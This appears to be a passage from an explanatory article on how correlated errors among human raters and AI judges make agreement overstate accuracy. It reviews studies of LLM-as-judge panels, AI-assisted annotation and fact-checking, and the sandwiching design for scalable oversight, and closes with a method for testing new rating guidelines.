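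In this example, the raters' mistakes are correlated across the full set of items, but not within the trick items or within the ordinary items. The raters don't copy each other.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern when AI models made rough estimates of quantities. When several copies of a model answered the same question, their deviations from the model's average answer were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). But the errors of different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60 across questions, because the models tended to guess too high or too low on the same questions.

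### Where shared errors come from

Separate groups can share errors because they follow the same guidelines. If the guidelines tell raters to accept any claim that has a citation, both groups will accept false claims with citations, and the most conscientious raters will do so most consistently. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) shows how closely people follow the examples in their instructions. When crowd workers wrote questions for a dataset called QASC, 57% of the examples they saw contained the phrase "What is", as did 48% of the questions in the finished dataset. This evidence is indirect, since the workers were writing questions rather than rating answers.

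Shared training and culture can have the same effect without any written rule. In the three-city study of faces, a second group from Kuala Lumpur would probably have confirmed the first group's unusual ratings of contentment.

People can make the same mistakes for different reasons. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Broomell and Budescu model the correlation between judges and find that much of it depends on how closely related the judges' cues are. Suppose one rater is too easily impressed by long answers and another by fluent ones. If long answers tend to be fluent, the two raters will overrate many of the same answers.

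Confident wording is another misleading cue. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowd workers' ratings with experts' on answers from AI models instructed to be more or less assertive. The crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the experts, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. A second crowd would probably have been misled by the same answers.

Some items are hard for everyone. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides a rater's error into the difficulty of the item, the rater's own stable tendencies, and noise that varies from one session to the next. A large, varied panel can average out much of the last two, but not the item's difficulty, which every member faces. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves unclear whether the bird or the cage can talk. The independence formula overestimates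 accuracy even when raters only guess on hard items, and it overestimates much more if most of them lean towards the same wrong answer.

Looking things up can help raters, but it can also lead separate groups to make the same errors. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports five studies in which searching online to check false news stories made people more likely to believe them. In the study that looked for an explanation, this effect was associated with low-quality search results. Two groups that use the same search engine may well find the same bad pages. Two groups that accept every suggestion from the same AI assistant will also agree on everything, including its mistakes.

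### How many independent raters is a panel worth?

A researcher with an answer key can measure how far two raters share errors by scoring each rating as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlating the two raters' scores across items. In the trick-item example, this correlation, ρ, is (0.17 − 0.26²) / (0.26 × 0.74), or about 0.53.

The researcher can then convert ρ into an effective number of raters. Suppose a panel has k raters, each rater's error score has variance v, and every pair of raters has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

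[kv + k(k − 1)ρv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

For m independent raters, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

As a panel grows, m approaches 1/ρ. In the trick-item example, two raters are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than two.

The clearest measurements come from AI judges, because it is cheap to have many models answer the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority vote of 100 people on each pair. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

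9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent ones. At this correlation, no panel of any size would be worth more than about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges matched the key on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge matched it on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The Dawid–Skene model, which assumes independence, matched the key on 70.7% of items, slightly fewer than the majority vote.

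The choice of items may have contributed to this result. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, and a model that disagrees with the majority on one of these isn't necessarily wrong. But the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 1.99 on a different task with fixed correct answers.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave five small open models two styles of prompt each, making ten judges that chose the better of two AI answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Ignoring this correlation can change the outcome of an evaluation. The team repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs of answers and tested whether the judges significantly preferred the better ones. For one type of question,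 the result was significant in 79% of the sets when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once.

Using different prompts or models did not remove the shared errors. Judges with the same style of prompt were no more correlated than judges with different styles. Models from the same family were less correlated than others on one dataset and more correlated on another. Even on the second dataset, the ten judges were equivalent to only about 3.4 independent judges. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also found no clear link between model family and shared errors after adjusting for model capability.

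More accurate models seem to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this across hundreds of models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged about 92% accuracy, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

The last figure may be too pessimistic, because when the answer key is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is marked wrong, which looks like a shared error. If 5% of the key were wrong, three judges that were right about 97% of the time and made independent errors would score 92%, and their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.56. When Hossain and colleagues added random mistakes to the key, the result for their ten open judges barely changed. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so a few extra false errors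 would affect their result much less. Kohli avoided the same benchmark, RewardBench 2, because language models had supplied some of its correct answers.

The effective number also doesn't measure accuracy. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five weak open models to six leading ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all 11 was right less often (91.5% of the time) than the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

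### Shared errors among people

Comparable measurements on human raters are scarce. They require ground truth and several separate ratings of each item. The best examples come from medicine, forensics and perception rather than from ratings of AI answers. These studies compare people within one pool, so they show how much individuals share errors, not how much two different populations do.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, asked medical trainees to judge whether growths on 30 lung scans were cancerous. The correct answers came from laboratory examination after surgery or from three years of follow-up. The 84 trainees who had no AI help were right 67.8% of the time on average. A majority vote of three would have been right 75.6% of the time with independent errors, but it was right only 70.5% of the time. (This gap was slightly larger for trainees who had learned with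 an AI tool, and smaller for those who used one while judging the scans.)

When one of the 84 trainees misread a scan, an average of 47 of the other 83 (57%) had misread it too. The overall error rate was 32%, so the correlation between trainees' errors was about 0.36, nearly as high as for Kohli's AI judges. The study's design probably raised the correlation, because the trainees had attended the same lecture and the researchers had chosen scans with a wide range of difficulty.

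Fingerprint examiners share fewer errors. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8% of true matches. By the study's estimate, a second examiner working independently would repeat 19% of these errors and catch or question the rest, which implies an error correlation of about 0.11. One reason for the low correlation is that a few examiners made a disproportionate share of the mistakes, so a randomly chosen second examiner was usually more accurate than the one who had made the error.

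Correlations can also vary greatly between pairs of people. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether two observers are right or wrong rather than on their answers. It is 0 if their errors are independent. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average of 0.489 for ten people on a test of how they group visual elements, with individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81.

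In the Gemini study, raters of AI answers may have shared some errors. If their errors had been independent, a majority of even three raters would have matched the gold labels about 84% of the time, but the crowd's majority matched only 80.6%.

Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, and suggests that the severe loss of independence is specific to AI judges. The comparison with human panels doesn't support this, because Kohli simulated those panels by drawing answers from the same 100 people whose majority vote was the answer key. Any mistake that most of those people shared would have been counted as correct.

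### An AI judge as the second group

An AI judge is a cheap second group that shares no raters with the human group, but it is less clear whether its errors are independent of the human raters' errors.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. They separately classified 100 texts from each study and gave the same texts and instructions to 13 AI models. In the seven tasks on which the people agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and alpha between the people and each model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven tasks, alpha was 0.28 among the people and 0.29 to 0.44 between the people and those models.

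People and models also struggled with the same texts. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched one person's rating 89% of the time when the other two people agreed about a text, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and unclear rules. When they rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement with most of the recent models rose as well. They also conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coding to that of a capable model.

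The case for replacing human coders is weaker. The people had no training or practice on the tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, also helped write the instructions that everyone followed. The main findings held for three studies with their original instructions, so GPT-5.5's involvement is less likely to explain them. But if people and models misread the same texts in the same way, their agreement would be just as high.

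The alternative annotator test has the same limitation. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents it as a way to help researchers decide whether an AI model can replace human raters. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or the omitted person agrees more with the remaining people. The model passes if, after a small allowance for being cheaper, it does significantly better than at least half of the people.

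The test compares the model with people because it assumes that gold labels are unavailable. In the trick-item example, it would penalise a model for being right. A perfect model would match a person on only 74% of items, while people would match one another on 82%. With three people, the omitted person would agree with the other two more than the model did on 15% of items, and the model would agree with them more than the omitted person did on 7%. The model could pass only with the help of the cost allowance. A model that shared the people's misconceptions would do as well as they did.

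AI judges are also least reliable on the questions where an independent check is most useful. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had financial professionals mark AI answers to difficult business questions, and added questions on maths and reasoning. They then asked AI judges to pick the correct answer from pairs with one right and one wrong. The results for GPT-4o, an older model, depended on whether it had answered the question correctly itself:

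| GPT-4o's kappa with the experts | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions it had answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

A researcher can tell from the low values in the second row that something is wrong, but only because the experts knew the answers. If the human raters had found the same questions difficult, they might have accepted the same wrong answers as the judge, and agreement could have been high. Newer models can answer more of these questions, but the problem will remain for the ones they get wrong.

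People and AI models don't share all their errors, so an AI judge can be a better second group than another group of people. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared doctors' diagnoses of more than 2,000 written cases with those of five AI models. When both members of a pair were wrong, two models gave the same wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a doctor did. When none of a model's five suggestions was correct, an individual doctor had listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of cases.

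The same difference can help people spot a bias that AI judges share. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five AI judges and two people compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the AI judges almost always preferred the formatted answer. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so they had no strong common preference. Two panels of AI judges would have agreed with each other and missed this bias. The comparison included only 30 pairs and two people, one of whom was the paper's first author, but the contrast was large.

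Human raters and AI judges may share other preferences. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) notes that AI judges tend to favour longer answers and that human ratings have biases of their own. If human raters also favour length, their agreement with an AI judge will make this preference look like a measure of quality.

### Reducing and detecting shared errors

The simplest precaution is to keep the second group from seeing the first group's ratings. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a study of second opinions in firearms examination, in which the odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times higher if that examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. A second examiner who rarely disagrees with the first can't catch many mistakes, though the extra disagreements don't prove that the blind examiners were more accurate.

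Blinding doesn't remove errors that both groups bring with them. To avoid sharing those errors, the groups need to differ in whatever is likely to mislead them. If the guidelines might contain a bad rule, a second team could write its own from the same statement of what the ratings are for. If a search engine might mislead both groups, one could work from reference books or primary sources. Changing something irrelevant, such as the raters' city when the problem is in the guidelines, makes the groups look more independent but doesn't make their errors more independent.

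A researcher who suspects that a surface feature biases raters can vary that feature and keep the content the same. If raters find fewer errors in a confident version of an answer than in a hesitant version with the same facts, they are responding to tone. This test reveals the bias without an answer key, but only for features that the researcher thinks to test. Each rater should see only one version, so that they don't notice the manipulation.

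For everything else, the most useful step is to have experts check a random sample of the items on which the groups agree. Teams often send experts only the disagreements, so they miss the errors that the groups share. In the trick-item example, the independence calculation predicts about one error in 100 agreed items, but experts would find about 21. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify mistakes that AI judges share. The check works only if the experts don't have the same misconception as the groups.

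Raters can also provide information about one another. The surprisingly popular method, which *Surprisingly Popular Voting* credits to Prelec and others, asks people for their own answer and how they think others will answer. It then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes. Those who say yes expect most others to agree, and many of those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to get it wrong. If the average prediction is that 75% will say yes, the method selects "no", because 35% gave that answer and only 25% were expected to. The method depends on a minority who know both the right answer and the common mistake, so it can't correct an error that nobody has noticed.

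Statistical models can allow for shared errors, but they need information from outside the ratings. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that the analyst has to know which medical tests depend on each other, ideally from understanding how the tests work. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, different assumptions about the form of this dependence can produce substantially different estimates of accuracy, and with ten or fewer tests it is usually very difficult to tell from the data which assumption is right. The paper proposes obtaining a gold standard for some of the patients. *JABER* (2026) applies a related idea to ratings by people and AI models, jointly estimating whether a label is correct and whether the raters share a persistent bias.

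The trick-item example shows why agreement data alone are not enough to measure accuracy. Every item has one answer that 90% of raters give. If that answer is always right, the raters' accuracy is 90%. If it is wrong on a fifth of the items, their accuracy is 74%. The ratings are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two, however many raters or groups there are. Knowing that a group is better than chance overall doesn't help either, because it is true in both cases.

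When all nine of Kohli's AI judges departed from the crowd's majority, about half of their answers were "contradiction", although the crowd's majority chose that label for only 16.5% of items. The models may have applied too broad a definition of contradiction, or they may have detected conflicts between sentences that most people overlooked. Their agreement with one another fits either explanation.

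## Whether rising agreement shows better ratings

A team that rewrites its guidelines, retrains its raters or gives them an AI tool may only need to know whether the raters have become more accurate, not exactly how accurate they are. Rising agreement between separate groups suggests that they have. Riley and colleagues interpreted it this way when separate groups of translators agreed more after revising earlier error marks. Errors that the groups share both before and after the change matter less for this comparison, because they lower accuracy equally both times. But guidelines, training and tools can also create or remove shared errors, and then agreement can change while accuracy stays the same or moves in the opposite direction.

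### Three ways to compare

Suppose a team gives some raters new guidelines for finding errors in AI answers. The team can then measure how much these raters agree with one another, with a second, separate group given the same guidelines, or with a reference group that never sees the new guidelines.

A second group with the same guidelines rules out some explanations for a rise in agreement, such as raters copying each other or picking up the habits of one office. But a bad rule in the new guidelines can still raise agreement by leading both groups to make the same errors. The reference group doesn't follow that rule, so those errors don't raise agreement with its ratings.

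When errors are independent, agreement with the reference group moves in the right direction. If the reference group is right with probability r, and the changed group's accuracy goes from p to p′, the formula for agreement under independent errors gives

change in agreement = (2r − 1)(p′ − p)

As long as the reference group beats chance, agreement rises and falls with accuracy, but by a smaller amount. If the reference group is right 70% of the time, a gain in accuracy from 70% to 80% raises agreement only from 58% to 62%. The same gain would raise agreement by two points if the reference group were right 60% of the time, and by nine points if it were right 95% of the time.

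If two groups both improved from 70% to 80% accuracy and their errors stayed independent, their agreement would rise from 58% to 68% of items. Comparing two changed groups therefore seems to be the more sensitive test, but it is also more sensitive to any error that both groups learned from the change.

The formula assumes that each group is equally accurate in every category. If that isn't true, raw agreement can fall when accuracy rises, and vice versa, even when errors are independent. Suppose 20% of sentences contain an error, and the reference raters catch only 40% of these errors but pass 95% of correct sentences. New guidelines raise the share of errors that the other group catches from 50% to 80%, and it still passes 95% of correct sentences. Raw agreement falls from 82.4% to 81.2%, because the reference raters have usually missed the errors that the other group now finds. Kappa rises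 from 0.22 to 0.31. When errors are rare, kappa or the covariance between the groups' ratings is a safer measure. The covariance always rises and falls with the changed group's balanced accuracy if the reference group's balanced accuracy is above 50%.

### Two groups that follow the same tool

In a hypothetical example, two groups of raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, so they agree on 58% of items. Both groups then get the same AI tool, which is also right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent of theirs. Raters copy the tool's answer on a random 60% of items and work as before on the rest.

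The groups choose separately when to copy, so both copy the tool on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of items, and there they always agree. On the other 64%, at least one group works alone, and they agree 58% of the time:

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.58 ≈ 0.73

Agreement has risen by 15 points, but accuracy is still 70% because every answer still comes from a source that is right 70% of the time. An evaluator who assumed independent errors would calculate from the new agreement rate that each group was right 84% of the time.

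A better test is to compare each group with an independent reference group that is right 70% of the time and has no access to the tool. Each group agrees with the reference group on 58% of items both before and after the change. If the tool were right only 60% of the time, the groups' accuracy would fall to 64% and their agreement with the reference group would fall to 56%, but their agreement with each other would still rise, to 71%.

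Rising agreement with the reference group shows better ratings only if that group's errors are unrelated to the tool's. If both rely on the same misleading web pages, raters who copy the tool's errors will also agree more with the reference group.

### Training that the reference group never had

Comparison with a reference group can also make an improvement look like a failure. In the trick-item example, two groups are each right 74% of the time and agree on 82% of items, because most raters in both groups get the same trick questions wrong. Suppose one group is trained to get 90% of these questions right. Its overall accuracy rises from 74% to 90%, but it agrees less often with the untrained group, which still gets most of them wrong.

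On ordinary items, the two groups still agree 82% of the time. On the trick items, one group is right 90% of the time and the other 10%, so they agree on only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Over all items, agreement is

0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 ≈ 0.69

Agreement with the untaught group has fallen by 13 points because the training worked. Agreement among the taught raters doesn't show the improvement either. It stayed at 82% because nine in ten of them used to give the same wrong answer to a trick question, and nine in ten now give the right one. Agreement with a second taught group would also be 82%.

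An expert could measure the whole improvement by checking only the items on which the taught and untaught groups disagree. The taught group is right on 76% of these items. Across all items, the taught group is right and the untaught group wrong on 23.4%, and the reverse is true on 7.4%. The difference is 16 points, which is also the gap between the taught group's 90% accuracy and the untaught group's 74%. This holds for any yes-or-no ratings, because an item on which the groups agree adds the same amount to both groups' accuracy.

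### Annotators with and without suggestions

Several experiments have tested what happens when people see labels suggested by an AI model. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019), experts marked each step of reasoning, such as forming a hypothesis or evaluating evidence, in short German texts where students of medicine or teaching explained a diagnosis. Some of the experts began to receive suggestions from a model, while a reference group never did.

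For the teaching texts, with two experts in each group, Krippendorff's alpha was:

| Phase | Within the group offered suggestions | Within the group never offered them | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suggestions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Suggestions, first phase | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Suggestions, second phase | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Suggestions, third phase | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
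| Suggestions switched off | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The last column is misleading on its own. Agreement between the groups rose from 0.65 to 0.73 when suggestions began, but agreement among the experts who never saw a suggestion rose by the same amount. Practice or easier texts could explain both rises. The suggestions seem to have added only the gap between the first two columns, and that added agreement did not extend to the reference group.

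Two raters who follow the same tool would show this pattern. The experts who received suggestions also agreed with the model's labels more than the other experts did, by 0.08 to 0.14. This difference shrank to 0.02 when the suggestions stopped. When each expert received suggestions from a separate model trained on that expert's earlier work, agreement within the group fell to 0.72, probably because the suggestions led the experts to different labels.

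Schulz and colleagues conclude that the suggestions caused negligible bias, because an expert with suggestions agreed with an unassisted expert as well as two unassisted experts agreed with each other. This is fair evidence that the suggestions did little harm, but it gives little sign that they made the labels more accurate. The suggestions more clearly helped with speed. On the teaching texts, the experts who had them became 20% faster than in earlier work, compared with 11% for the others.

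With two people per group, one person's habits can shift any of these figures. In a later phase without suggestions, the gap between the groups returned (0.74 versus 0.67). On the medical texts, suggestions barely changed agreement once the team excluded a phase in which one unassisted expert labelled very differently from everyone else.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had a much larger sample and found a much stronger effect. They recruited 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the workers chose from 20 themes for 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, either unaided or with suggestions from GPT-4, an older model. The team then calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the workers had also chosen:

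| Workers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions. Full consensus reached 38% when the interface had already highlighted the suggested labels. These are percentages of the labels GPT-4 proposed, so they exclude themes that the workers agreed on but GPT-4 missed.

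The suggestions changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Unaided workers gave four excerpts the label for basing health decisions on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text gave it to 19. The suggestions also made GPT-4 appear more accurate. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, was 0.47 when measured against the unaided workers' majority labels and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Workers felt more confident with suggestions, but they weren't faster.

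Schroeder and colleagues point out that giving several people the same suggestions inherently raises agreement. Researchers can therefore take the rise as a good sign only if they have reason to think the model's labels are more correct than the people's. This experiment does not show whether they are, because the themes were open to interpretation and there was no separate answer key.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment in which four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions. All four agreed with GPT-4 more when they had its suggestions, and their average kappa with its labels was 0.72, compared with 0.44 unaided. They also worked more than twice as fast with the suggestions.

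Choi and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They reason that the suggestions must have caused the convergence because nothing else differed between the two conditions. That argument is convincing, but experts would also converge on the model if they accepted its suggestions because they were good. To distinguish this from anchoring, the team would have needed more unaided experts on each interview. Each interview had one unaided expert and one with suggestions, so the team could not measure how much two unaided experts would agree.

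### When researchers take agreement as quality

These experiments call into question the conclusion of *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), which describes higher agreement between translators as "suggesting higher annotation quality". In that study, professional translators looked for errors in German translations after an AI system had marked likely ones. They could delete, move or add marks before scoring each translation. Two separate sets of translators given the same AI marks agreed more than translators who started with unmarked text.

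Both sets had seen the same marks, so this compares two groups that the marks had influenced. The translators averaged 1.63 error marks per passage, close to the AI system's 1.51 and far above the 0.45 of translators who worked alone. They may have found real errors that people usually overlook, or kept marks that they would never have made themselves. Zouhar and colleagues attribute some of the higher agreement to bias.

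Their better evidence comes from errors they planted. They damaged some translations, for example by replacing the end of a sentence with nonsense, and made sure the AI system didn't mark the damage. Translators with AI help marked 71% of the planted errors, compared with 56% for those without it, so they were clearly not just accepting what the system showed them. But translators with AI help scored the damaged version lower than the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without it. These results are mixed, but unlike the agreement figures, they are based on errors the researchers knew were there.

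A tool can also influence the reference scores used to measure raters' error. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos on a five-point scale, first alone and then after seeing an AI judge's scores and reasons. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI judge's commentary, so experts who moved towards the AI judge's scores could appear more accurate without being so.

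Dong and colleagues recognised the problem and built a second reference from the experts' first ratings, which were made without AI help. The AI judge's average error was 0.55 points against the first reference and 0.85 against the second. The two references differ in other ways too, so the AI commentary may not explain the whole gap. It is also hard to tell what caused the experts' own improvement, because no group looked at the videos' scores a second time without AI help.

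### Ten versions of a fact-checking assistant

The Google DeepMind study of sentences written by Gemini had a better design for distinguishing whether assistance helped raters or influenced them. After the first wave of ratings, Jain and colleagues tested an AI assistant that breaks a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict with a level of confidence. They divided crowd workers into ten separate groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without the assistant, eight saw different parts of its output, and the last saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

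The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them, so following it blindly would have made the raters worse. The percentages of correct ratings for three of the groups were:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
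| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the other figures) |

Evidence alone helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right but did serious harm when it was wrong, and the net gain was not significant. Search results without selected evidence (68.7%) and the two opposing arguments (64.9%) each made little difference.

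The benefit of showing raters evidence is less certain than the harm from showing them verdicts. Evidence alone was the only one of nine forms of assistance that significantly beat unassisted work (p = 0.023), and with nine forms tested, one result of that size is fairly likely by chance. Evidence alone was also not significantly better than most of the other forms. The loss of accuracy when raters saw reasoning and a wrong verdict was much clearer (p < 0.001).

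In a follow-up, the team used the assistant's verdict on sentences where its confidence was above 62%. For the rest, it used the majority vote of assisted raters, who had seen evidence. This combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 89.3% for the same combination with unassisted raters.

"Right" in all these figures means matching the gold labels, so the study compares its crowd workers with a more trusted group of raters. It doesn't report how far the ten groups agreed with one another. The percentages in the table allow a rough estimate, however. Suppose that raters' errors were independent among the sentences where the assistant was right, and also among those where it was wrong. Agreement would then have been:

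| What raters saw | Accuracy | Two raters who both saw it | One such rater and one unassisted rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67% | 57% | 57% |
| Search results and evidence | 73% | 62% | 59% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 70% | 66% | 59% |

This is an inference from Jain and colleagues' results, not one of their findings. If it is roughly right, an evaluator who chose the version with the highest agreement between assisted raters would have picked evidence with reasoning and verdicts, which led by four points, even though raters who saw only evidence were more accurate. The real difference in agreement could be larger, because a persuasive wrong explanation would mislead many raters on the same sentence.

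Comparison with unassisted raters would have worked better, but it would have shown a tie. Unassisted raters also did worse on the sentences that the assistant got wrong, so their errors were related to the assistant's. For them, the factor 2r − 1 is 0.43 where the assistant was right and 0.23 where it was wrong. Agreement with them would therefore reflect the benefit of a good verdict almost twice as strongly as the harm from a bad one.

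### Why timing matters

Jain and colleagues repeated the unassisted condition in every wave and found that accuracy rose without any new tool. Unassisted raters were right on 75.1% of all the sentences in the first wave, and raters from the same pool were right on 82.7% in the third. The researchers attribute the rise to practice on this task and on other teams' fact-checking work.

On the 280 difficult sentences, unassisted accuracy rose from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% in the third. Raters in the third wave who saw the assistant's full output, including its confidence, were right on 70.0%. Comparing them with the second wave's unassisted raters would show a gain of 2.7 points, but they were 4.1 points less accurate than the unassisted raters in their own wave. Seeing the evidence alone no longer made a significant difference either.

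The same problem arises when the reference group improves. Suppose a group stays at 75.1% accuracy while its reference group goes from 75.1% to 82.7%. With independent errors, their agreement rises from 62.6% to 66.4%. A real ten-point gain in the first group's accuracy, measured against a reference group that is right 70% of the time, would raise agreement by about the same amount, four points. An evaluator who collects new reference ratings after changing the guidelines could easily credit the guidelines for a rise that came from the reference group's practice.

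### Sandwiching

The most useful reference group is one that is nearly always right. In AI safety research, a design called sandwiching uses experts as the reference group. It addresses scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues credit the proposal to Cotra (2021) in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

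Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers with the model's help. They aren't allowed to consult experts or anything experts have written for the task. When they think they have succeeded, experts judge the results. In one example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and doctors then check the advice.

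Keeping the experts out until then matters for the same reason that a reference group shouldn't see new guidelines. If doctors had helped to write the instructions, later agreement with them could come from the instructions. It would also be sensible for the experts to answer before they see anyone else's answers, since a capable model might help non-experts write persuasive but wrong explanations.

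Experts are less likely than most people to hold the popular misconceptions that make trick items hard to detect. But they can still make the same mistakes as the model, for instance if both learned from the same outdated textbooks.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with models that are now long out of date, using existing answer keys instead of experts. People who could question a chatbot got 75% of a set of exam questions right, compared with 57% for people working alone and at most 66% for the model. When the four participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Without the answer key, the researchers could not have detected this gap from the participants' confidence or agreement.

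Sandwiching is meant to find supervision methods that work on tasks where experts can check them, in the hope that the same methods will work where nobody can. It doesn't provide a reference for those harder tasks.

### A design for testing new guidelines or tools

An evaluator with yes-or-no ratings could put these lessons together as follows:

1. Assign raters at random to the old guidelines or the new ones, and have both groups rate the same random sample of items during the same period, with one rating per item from each group.
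2. Choose a reference group that has never seen the new guidelines. Experts are best. If none are available, use people who work from different sources or instructions.
3. Send the reference group every item on which the old and new groups disagree, mixed with a random sample of the items on which they agree. Don't tell the reference raters what anyone else answered.
4. On the disputed items, count how often the reference group sides with each group. Subtract one count from the other and divide by the total number of items, including those on which the groups agreed.

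The result is the new group's agreement with the reference group minus the old group's. Items that the old and new groups rated the same add nothing to this difference, because the reference group agrees with both groups or with neither. The reference group can therefore skip most of these items, but rating a few of them can reveal errors that both sets of guidelines produce.

How many items does this take? Suppose the old guidelines make raters right 70% of the time and the new ones 80%, the reference group is right 70% of the time, and all errors are independent. The difference to detect, D, is the four points between 58% and 62%. The old and new groups disagree on a share d = 38% of items. With n items, the standard error of the difference is

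√[(d − D²) / n]

For an 80% chance that a 95% confidence interval will exclude zero, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.38 − 0.04²) / 0.04² ≈ 1,850

With the sample rounded up to 1,900 items, a typical result would be 722 disputed items, with the reference group siding with the new guidelines on 399 and the old ones on 323. The difference is 76 out of 1,900, or 4.0 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 6.8. If the evaluator knows that the reference group is right 70% of the time (r = 0.7), dividing by 2r − 1 = 0.4 gives an estimated accuracy gain of 10 points, with an interval from 3 to 17. The evaluator could be fairly confident that the new guidelines were better, but the size of the improvement would still be uncertain.

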